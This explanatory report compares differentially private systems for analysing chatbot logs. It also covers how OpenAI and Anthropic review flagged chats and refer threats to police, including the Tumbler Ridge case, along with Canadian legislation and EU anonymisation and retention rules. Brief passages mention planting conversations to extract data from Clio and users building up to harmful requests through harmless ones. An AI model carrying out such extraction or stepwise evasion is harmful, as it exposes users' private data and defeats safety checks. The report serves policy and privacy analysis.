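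CALLIOPE and Urania were both tested at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. A judge model read a few texts from one cluster and tried to pick the right description of it. It did much better with CALLIOPE's descriptions than with Urania's, even though Urania had used twice the stated ε, which if anything gave it an advantage. But the tests used material such as banking queries, film reviews and news articles, not long chatbot conversations. Processing a million short requests costs about $175 with CALLIOPE, compared with $40 with Urania.

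As ε shrinks, CALLIOPE's topics become broader, while Urania's clusters become partly random. In the extreme case, no keyword passes the threshold and the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. An economist might still find those topics usable, but they could mislead a safety analyst, because the list would look sensible while containing nothing new from the data.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, start from the questions that analysts want to answer. For example, an analyst might ask which symptoms patients mention and which tests doctors suggest for each symptom. SHIP then works in three steps:

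1. A model turns the questions into attributes, such as symptom and suggested test.
2. For each attribute, SHIP builds categories up to three levels deep, such as mathematics, then calculus, then differential calculus. It keeps the categories that enough conversations share, after adding noise, and a model suggests others that the noise may have hidden.
3. SHIP measures noisy counts of how the categories combine and generates an artificial table with similar patterns. Its rows don't correspond to real conversations.

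Analysts can query the table any number of times without further privacy loss, because the table is already private. They cannot easily use Urania's clusters to study how symptoms relate to tests, because each conversation is in only one cluster.

To compare systems with different kinds of output, Chen and colleagues wrote 300 questions with definite answers about each of two collections, WildChat and SynChat. SynChat consists of 10,000 artificial conversations for which the team knew the right categories. A software agent answered the questions using only what each system had published, and a judge model scored the answers. The table shows the share of correct answers. Flat-Open is a simpler system with only one level of categories.

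| System | WildChat, ε = 1 | WildChat, ε = 5 | WildChat, ε = 10 | SynChat, ε = 1 | SynChat, ε = 5 | SynChat, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 23.3% |
| Flat-Open | 45.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% | 26.0% | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 67.0% |

SHIP is clearly better at answering this kind of question, though the test favours it. The questions are about shares and comparisons, which can be read from a table but mostly not from a list of cluster descriptions. The reference answers also came from three-level categories like SHIP's. SHIP's score on WildChat was higher at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, even though ε = 10 adds less noise, which should help. Each system answered the questions only once, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

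SHIP still misses rare categories and handles sequences poorly. Chen and colleagues used it to record the order of topics in conversations that covered several. Even at ε = 10, it reported too many short sequences and failed to recover the long ones, because few conversations cover exactly the same topics in the same order. This could matter for safety, since a user may lead up to a harmful request through a series of harmless ones.

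### Google's study of image requests

Google has used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images. Nobody on the team looked at an image or read a prompt. Urania sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, and a model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object. The team dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

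The published clusters range from "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" to organic chemistry diagrams. Nearly 80% of the requests in the clusters about social media trends involved people, while meme formats were rare.

All the statistics together have a total of ε ≤ 0.04 with δ = 0, far stricter than anything in Urania's original tests. An observer at even odds about one conversation could reach only 51%. Random sampling makes such a low figure easier to achieve, because any given conversation probably isn't in the sample. Chen and colleagues give the formula, where r is the share of conversations sampled:

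ε = ln(1 + r(e^(ε of the sample) − 1))

If Google had sampled one conversation in 1,000, it could have used about ε = 3.7 on the sample and still had ε = 0.04 overall. A very large service can therefore get both strong privacy and useful results by sampling, but a clinic with 1,000 patients would have too little data left after discarding nearly all of it.

However, the guarantee protects a single conversation, so it is weaker for people who make images in many conversations. For someone with 30 conversations, the limit is ε = 1.2, which means that an observer who starts at even odds on whether that person's conversations were included could become at most 77% confident that they were. For someone with 100 conversations, the limit is ε = 4, or 98% confidence.

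Tucker-Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the model's labels by reading the conversations, and they treat the results as showing direction and rough order. They also analysed only the text of requests, so if a user uploaded two photos and wrote "make this look like this," the analysis would miss what the user wanted.

The study reveals little about misuse because of what the team chose to study, not because of differential privacy. The team removed conversations outside its five categories, which covered social media, marketing, education, online shopping and architecture. Within the social category, it kept only clusters that matched trends it already knew about. Sexual images of real people would therefore probably not have appeared even if they were common.

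### What the noise hides from a safety team

The main objection to using differential privacy for safety work is that it hides the cases that matter most. The strength of this objection depends on whether the team is looking for one person, a small group or a new kind of harm.

No differentially private result can reliably name an offender. Suppose a program publishes the account name of anyone who asks for help with a biological weapon. Without the offender's record, the chance that it publishes that name is zero. The definition then says that the chance with the record is at most

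e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

or perhaps one in a million. Better engineering can't fix this, because a program that usually caught the offender would violate the definition.

An alarm that doesn't name users has a similar problem detecting single cases. Suppose a perfect classifier counts weapons requests, and the team accepts a false alarm in 1% of reports. With ε = 1, a single request can raise the chance of an alarm to at most 2.7%. Small groups are much easier to detect. If five users each made one request, an alarm set at a noisy count of 3.9 would go off 83% of the time.

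So differential privacy works well for counting a known harm, even a fairly rare one. The noise it adds hardly matters for larger counts. If a random sample contains 400 conversations of some kind, sampling alone makes the count uncertain by about 39 in either direction, compared with 3 from the noise.

The noise in each answer grows quickly when the team has many questions. If it divides ε = 1 equally among 100 questions about the same conversations, each gets ε = 0.01, and the noise grows to ±300, which would hide five weapons requests.

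New harms are hardest to find, because nobody has written a question about them. Suppose only 12 landlords have asked about evictions so far. Even if the software put exactly those 12 conversations in one cluster, the cluster would pass the threshold of 14.1 only 6% of the time. In Urania, "eviction" would also have to be on the keyword list. With 100 landlords, the cluster would easily pass the threshold, but Urania's high-privacy setting missed most topics anyway.

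Supporters of differential privacy can reply that publishing findings and catching offenders require different tools. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents Urania as a way to understand "high-level use cases," not to investigate accounts. A developer could publish its statistics with differential privacy and let a few authorised staff investigate abuse under strict access rules. Anthropic already separates the two tasks this way, although its published research relies on Clio's informal protections instead of differential privacy.

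This reply works well for publishing statistics and for enforcement, but less well for the landlords. Finding them requires looking at small groups, though not at anyone's name, so a developer that wants to catch such a harm early has to search data without the formal guarantee. Once it knows what to look for, it can count the conversations with differential privacy and publish the result. Differential privacy is therefore a strong choice for published figures, especially those released every month, but a poor replacement for internal safety investigations.

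### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the published results, but it doesn't protect the logs themselves. Urania needs a model to read every conversation in plain text, and the company still holds the originals. An employee with access could read them, a hacker could steal them, or a court could order the company to hand them over. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't address the risks of collecting data in one place or of having an outside company's model process it.

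Google addresses some of these risks with a separate tool, confidential federated analytics, which it uses to study AI features that run on people's own devices (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). According to slides from a 2026 Google talk published by the computing association USENIX, neither the analyst nor the system's operator can see the data. A model extracts labels from each transcript, and the system releases only noisy totals. The slides give ε = 1 per user for discovering the labels, so that guarantee covers everything a person contributed, not just one conversation.

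Differential privacy also doesn't prevent small-group disclosure. With ε = 1, the published count of the 60 islanders who asked about bankruptcy would usually be between 57 and 63, which reveals as much about the island as the exact number would. A developer that wants to prevent this has to decide which subjects and places are too sensitive to publish together.

Differential privacy also makes it harder to show that the published statistics are accurate. Cohen and colleagues note that publishing their own quality scores would not be private, because the scores depend on the original texts. A company can accept a weaker privacy guarantee in order to publish such scores, test its method on public data such as WildChat, or ask readers to trust its results.

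## When do staff read a conversation, and when do they tell the police?

A developer can't identify an offender from a differentially private result, so it needs identifiable conversations to stop a dangerous user. Staff usually read a conversation only after software has flagged it, and very few flags lead to a call to the police. OpenAI has published the test it applies before contacting the police, but Anthropic's test is much harder to determine.

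### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a closer look.
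3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.
4. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

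Most cases don't go past the third step, even when the violation involves violence. There are also milder measures than a ban. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

OpenAI handles threats of self-harm differently. ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while plans to hurt others go to human review, according to an earlier OpenAI post described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but it doesn't show them the conversation.

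The second step intrudes most on privacy, because harmful conversations are so rare that many flags will be wrong. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a scene in which a man plans a shooting. A reviewer might read the scene, along with the novelist's earlier chats about her own depression, and then dismiss the flag. OpenAI's account of the process doesn't mention telling such users that someone has read their conversations.

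### Clio in safety investigations

At Anthropic, an investigation can also start from a suspicious cluster. As the first section explained, Clio's safety runs drop the minimum group sizes and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Dropping both safeguards is necessary because the minimum sizes would hide a ring of three accounts, and the audit would delete a cluster whose description named the person the ring was harassing.

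Staff who follow up a suspicious cluster open the flagged conversations in a secure environment. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety runs also cover some traffic from developers who build on Claude, but not from trusted organisations whose conversations Anthropic has agreed not to store.

Anthropic doesn't automatically ban users because of the cluster their chats were put in, since some innocent users would lose their accounts. Some would be banned because Clio had put their chats in the wrong cluster. Others, perhaps many, would be banned for chats that fit the cluster but broke no rule, because cluster names tend to sound worse than the conversations in them.

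A person planning an attack alone would not form a cluster, so detecting such cases depends on classifiers and reviewers. These are also the cases in which a developer is most likely to wonder whether to call the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose messages referred to gun violence. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police and decided against it. OpenAI banned the account instead. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

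OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's senior staff to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to him that the reviewers had considered a police referral but decided against it because, from what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

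The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed the shooter's second account. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary didn't say when the shooter had opened it or what the conversations contained.

The letter also describes a change to the referral criteria. OpenAI now accepts that someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if the account were discovered today.

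O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago," and her letter is dated 16 days after the attack, so OpenAI seems to have loosened its criteria after banning the shooter's account but before the attack. If someone had then reviewed earlier bans for violence, the account might have been reported to the police. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review in the letter.

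O'Leary promised further changes, including a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Families of victims have sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026).

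It is hard to say whether the original decision was reasonable. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable," but he was judging only the process, because the company had not given the messages to the government or the public. The records that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose in December may eventually allow a better judgement.

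### What Canada has proposed

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would regulate chatbots along with social media. It would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations." It would apply to publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as one with a friend or therapist. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

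The bill's crisis measures cover violence as well as self-harm and suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill allows for regulations on what operators must do in an emergency, and those regulations may determine how close it comes to requiring them to call the police. One of its general clauses is headed "Proactive search of content not required," which suggests that the government didn't want to make companies look for threats.

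The bill is clearer about disclosure. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*, which relays the government's announcement, says chatbot services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. The law firm BLG (2026) lists "law-enforcement notification processes" among the things operators would have to report. If such a rule had been in force in 2025, Canadian officials could have read OpenAI's criteria before the attack and objected to them.

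British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effect would depend on the details.

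### How often OpenAI contacts the authorities

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to a 30 October post that its *Safety* news page lists as "Community safety report and new protections for teens." ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier, so OpenAI's threshold leads to few referrals, at most about one for every four million users.

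The post said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but the number alone can't show that. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what is missing:

- which countries and agencies received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a particular person
- how many led to an arrest or a charge
- how the total compares with earlier quarters

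OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

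That complaint deserves an answer, because ChatGPT's replies could change what the messages mean. "And then what would I do?" reads very differently if ChatGPT had just suggested writing a crime story. The dates are also a problem for OpenAI. If the farmer's 54 days ended on 13 August, they began around 20 June, so the referral that led to his arrest was probably not one of the 200.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It will include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work, but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

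Referrals to the police are only one way for information about users to reach the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. That is roughly 300 times the rate of police referrals, partly because US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, and hash matching can recognise known images without anyone guessing what a user intends.

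Governments also ask OpenAI for data. The table compares the first half of 2026 with figures OpenAI published for the previous six months. Requests for account data, such as subpoenas, don't cover what the user wrote.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data only | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Conversation content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
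| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794. For 2026, OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of requests that led to disclosure or the number of accounts affected, so readers can't tell whether the company still turns down nine in ten emergency requests. These categories don't include the referrals OpenAI makes to police without a request.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

In September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a local station's account that Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. The woman now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a diary.

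TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) dates the message to 26 September, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that the user later mentioned getting a new gun. The gun would matter to a reviewer because it suggests she may have had the means to carry out the threat. These accounts rest largely on the arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

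San Francisco police records show that Anthropic reported threats against its staff and offices at least nine times in 2026. Five of those threats came from chats with Claude or customer support. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises the San Francisco Standard's reporting on the records, says that Anthropic gave the police identifying details in all five cases, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

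In July, for instance, a user told Claude that they were taking explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. An Anthropic analyst reported the threat to the police the next day but said he didn't consider it credible. In August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights." The user later said he had been joking. The employee who reported him told the police that he mainly wanted the incident on record.

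A third user, in Oklahoma, couldn't get a refund and wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic's security employee found that he had a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the Standard that Anthropic had been right to report him. He also said he still uses Claude, so Anthropic apparently didn't ban him. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter without making a report.

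These cases show that Anthropic doesn't always require a threat to be credible before reporting it. They don't establish that it reports doubtful threats against other people, because any business might call the police about a bomb threat, even a doubtful one. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for its referrals. OpenAI at least states in its policy that it looks for an imminent and credible risk to others.

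### Should the law require companies to report threats?

Supporters of a legal duty point out that OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter eight months before the attack. They say the failure came later, when a private company decided by itself what the police should know. Solomon said that a company's own review isn't enough to protect the public, and Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to change the law if OpenAI didn't change its approach. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to report violence, and argues that chatbot companies have no clear legal obligation to report it.

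How much a legal duty to report would achieve depends on its threshold. A law that covered only imminent and credible threats would not have required a report in June 2025, because OpenAI's reviewers thought the threat was neither. To include the shooter's account, the law would have had to cover weaker warnings, perhaps every account banned for violence. OpenAI's October figures don't include the number of such bans, so it is unclear whether this would add a few hundred reports a year or many thousands.

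Reporting more conversations to the police would lead to more false alarms. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that a vast amount of what people type into ChatGPT could suggest some risk, and that the police often lack the expertise to assess it. Some of it comes from people with mental health problems, and sending armed officers to them could be dangerous. OpenAI has warned that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

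Supporters can reply that trained reviewers already filter out most false alarms, which is presumably why OpenAI's looser criteria still produce only about 200 referrals a quarter. But OpenAI made those referrals by choice, and a company facing fines would have more reason to report doubtful cases, as an Epoch Times opinion piece on the Canadian bill argues. The piece, shared by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, also contends that the bill's obligations are unclear. The penalties reach 3% of a company's global revenue. If a company can be fined for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless person, it will probably report too much.

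People might also stop confiding in chatbots. The woman in Florida seems to have believed she was writing in private, and other users will have read about her arrest. If fear of being reported keeps people silent, the result could be deaths as well as a loss of privacy. O'Leary promises in the letter that ChatGPT will try to calm people down and direct them to local help, but it can't do that for someone who is too afraid to mention violent thoughts. The police would also get no warning. Still, some people will keep confiding in chatbots whatever the policy is, and nobody can tell from these few cases how many would stop.

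The objection about surveillance is that the police normally need legal authority to obtain someone's conversations, but with a referral the company searches them and gives the police what it finds before any judge is involved. Geist says people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state."

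Geist's comparison is inexact because Google only carries an email, whereas ChatGPT answers the user and might help plan an attack. That gives OpenAI a stronger reason to look at conversations. OpenAI already scans them to enforce its own rules, so a duty to report what it finds would not by itself create the monitoring, but it would make it hard for a company to reduce monitoring later.

Geist would start by making companies disclose their standards, and would legislate further if they refused or the standards proved inadequate. This order seems better, because a government can't set a sensible threshold without knowing how many accounts companies ban for violence, how many they refer and how often the police find a real threat. Disclosure would not have been enough to stop the Tumbler Ridge attack, though. A narrower rule might have done more, by requiring a company to recheck the accounts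 it has already banned for violence whenever it loosens its referral criteria. The police could then have received the shooter's name before February, although nobody knows whether they could have prevented the attack.

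## How long may conversations be kept, and when do they stop being personal data?

A company can recheck the accounts it banned months ago only if it has kept their conversations. European data protection law lets a company keep personal data for as long as a stated purpose requires, and sets no fixed number of days. This limit no longer applies once the data are anonymous, but deleting the names with software is rarely enough to make a chat anonymous. A court can also order a company to hand over any logs it still holds.

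### The European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. It also applies to American companies that offer chatbots to people in the EU. Five of its rules matter most for conversation logs:

- A company needs a **legal basis** for each use of the data. The law lists six, including the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interests."
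- Under **purpose limitation**, the company has to say what it wants the data for and can't later use them for something incompatible. It couldn't build advertising profiles from logs it kept only to catch fraud.
- **Data minimisation** means using no more data than the purpose needs. A team that counts refusals doesn't need users' payment records.
- **Storage limitation** means deleting or anonymising the data once the purpose no longer requires them.
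- The **right to erasure** lets people have their data deleted in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs them. There are exceptions, including one for data that someone needs for a legal claim.

Consent is an awkward basis for safety monitoring, because a fraudster could refuse it. A developer is more likely to argue that it has a legitimate interest, which takes three steps. Suppose it scans chats for people writing fake bank messages. It first has to name a lawful interest, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. It then has to show that the scanning is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. It can point out that testing before release can't catch people who haven't started using the model. Finally, it has to show that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Automated scanning, short retention and strict limits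 on which staff can read a chat help with this last step.

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects unless an exemption applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exemptions. The island vet's question about her lupus drugs is health data, so a developer that scans it needs an exemption as well as a legal basis. Explicit consent is one exemption. Another covers substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it. A third covers protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it is unlikely to cover scanning millions of people's chats for signs of suicidal planning.

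The developer can't easily set the sensitive chats aside, because it has to scan a chat with software to find out whether it concerns someone's health. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a dataset that mixes sensitive and other data counts as sensitive as a whole if the company can't process the parts separately. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cites this ruling in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

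Turning chats into anonymous statistics doesn't avoid the problem either. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data. Running Clio on the vet's chat would therefore need a legal basis and a health exemption, even if nothing about her appeared in the results. The company can normally rely on the same basis and exemption as before if the anonymising is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. Anonymising the data immediately and deleting the originals strengthens a claim of legitimate interest. Clustering chats but leaving the originals in users' accounts helps that claim less.

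### The three criteria for anonymity

The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 to update guidance from 2014. The draft treats data as anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero. Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so it doesn't require a name.

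The draft has three criteria:

1. **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person.
2. **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset.
3. **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the company has to examine whether that failure could be used to identify a real person.

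The third criterion doesn't count conclusions that rest on general knowledge. Suppose published clusters showed that people who ask about lupus often ask about tiredness too. A neighbour who knew about the vet's illness might guess that the vet was tired, but the guess would be just as good if the vet had never used the chatbot. One way to check, according to the draft, is to recompute the results without the person's records and see whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy limits how much the results can depend on any one person's records, so results with a small ε should do well on this criterion.

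A company can apply the criteria in two ways. In the contextual approach, it works out who might obtain the data and what each of them could realistically do. This follows the legal standard closely, but the company may overlook someone's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. In the simplified approach, it ignores these differences and assumes that if a technique exists, someone can use it. The company may then treat some data as personal when the law doesn't require it. It can also use the simplified approach to find possible attacks and then the contextual one to judge whether anyone is likely to carry them out. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), suggests that the simplified approach may be the more defensible starting point for organisations with sensitive information, which would include most chatbot companies.

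### From a raw chat to a cluster of 500 users

The table applies the criteria to the vet's conversation, assuming that an outsider has obtained the data but not the developer's other records.

| Form of the data | No record isolation | No linkage | No inference | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chat with account data | Fails | Fails | Fails | Personal |
| Chat without her name | Fails, because the island has only one vet | Fails if a public register lists vets by place | Fails, because it reveals her lupus | Personal |
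| One-sentence summary | Depends on how unusual the request is | Probably passes | Probably passes | Possibly anonymous |
| Cluster of 500 users | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Usually anonymous |

The raw chat is clearly personal data, so a company wouldn't need to work through the criteria. Removing her name changes little, for the reasons given in the first section.

The summary is harder to classify. Many people could have asked for "dosing advice on adding a second medication to an existing lupus treatment." But when Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's summary step on medical chats, the summaries often kept the patient's gender or age, and each extra detail makes a summary more likely to be unique. A company would also store many summaries together, and under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. If one summary in a million identified someone, the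 company would have to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handled that summary separately.

The cluster has no individual records to isolate or link, so the main danger is inference. The EDPB gives the example of a company that pays six engineers a total of €550,000 a year. If another report shows that five of them earn €480,000 in total, anyone can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Information about a group can also reveal something about each of its members. If a manager learns that everyone on a team took part in a survey and nobody gave a score above 3, they know that each team member has a critical view. A cluster of 500 people who all worked for one firm could have the same problem.

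Planted conversations are a harder case. Under the draft, an attack that works on only one person can count as successful if the attacker can be confident enough in the result, but not if the attacker can't tell which of many guesses is right. The cautious attacker in *CLIOPATRA* could be confident, because every answer it gave with Claude models was correct. So a cluster would fail the third criterion if planting were reasonably likely in a real study.

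Anthropic argues that planting is unlikely because it takes too much effort for the reward. The EDPB warns companies against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to assess and may change, but allows them to weigh the value of the information against the cost of obtaining it. Random sampling and secret timing, which make an attack expensive, therefore support Anthropic's argument better than the suggestion that nobody would bother. A promise from outside researchers not to identify anyone would add little, because the draft treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection.

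The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money needed for re-identification, and it recommends safety margins and periodic retesting. Li's success in matching redacted interviews to scientific papers suggests the advice is sensible. The advice matters most for published data, because a company can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

A developer that still holds the original logs can usually match a nameless chat or a detailed summary to the account it came from. Those records are therefore still personal data for the developer, even if an outsider couldn't identify anyone from them, and the storage limit still applies. A cluster can be anonymous even for the developer, unless the developer keeps a list of the accounts in it, as it would need to for a safety investigation.

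The final rules may differ from the draft, on which the EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood, a proposed reform of EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, would also change the definition of personal data. It would add to the GDPR parts of a court ruling under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB opposed that change.

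### How long companies keep chats

OpenAI described its retention periods in June 2025 in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI also removes business customers' API traffic from its logs after 30 days. ChatGPT Enterprise customers set their own retention periods. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it also deletes conversations within 30 days if a user turns off chat history.

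OpenAI makes exceptions for legal and security reasons, and its page gives no maximum retention period for them. If a safety classifier flags a chat, the user therefore can't tell from the page how long OpenAI will keep it.

Anthropic was more specific about flagged chats. Its late-2025 policy let it keep their text for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. It deleted most other chats within 30 days of the user deleting them, but could keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. At that time, Google deleted saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chose a different period. It kept temporary chats for up to 72 hours, compared with OpenAI's 30 days for unsaved ones. It could keep chats that a human reviewer had seen for up to three years, even after the user deleted them. Companies revise these periods, and Anthropic, for example,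 introduced its five-year limit in August 2025.

Investigators often need records that go back more than 30 days. The Brazilian farmer from the previous section allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT for two months, so a 30-day record would have covered only half of that time. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the attack. Researchers need old chats too. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, for instance, a developer will want to know who had already used it.

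One compromise is to delete most chats quickly and keep flagged ones for longer, though most of the flagged chats may be harmless. At the error rates in the first section's example, a developer that handled a million conversations a day and kept the flagged ones for two years would be holding about 8 million flagged conversations at any time, about 7.3 million of them from people who had broken no rule. It could avoid much of this by deleting the extra copy of a flagged conversation as soon as a reviewer dismissed the flag.

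Deleting chats too early can also harm users. The Canadian regulators' principles for generative AI call for limits on retention, but also for keeping data long enough for people to exercise their right to see it, particularly when a company has made a decision about them. Someone who lost an account because a conversation was wrongly flagged may need that conversation to appeal.

### What the Canadian regulators found

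On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) says OpenAI released them without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information and when to delete it.

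Besides its 30-day rule, OpenAI kept chats that it used for training for up to three years, after filtering out personal identifiers and unlinking the chats from users' accounts. By the EDPB's criteria, many of these chats would probably still be personal data even with the names removed. Because the chats are unlinked, OpenAI may also be unable to tell which ones belong to a user who later asks for deletion.

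OpenAI had no retention schedule for the raw text it had collected from websites. It kept the text as long as it was needed to train new models, and said that researchers needed to be able to repeat, audit and refine earlier training runs. The regulators replied that keeping data longer than necessary increases the harm if someone steals it. They also noted that OpenAI had provided no documents to support its claim that it regularly reviewed whether it still needed its training data.

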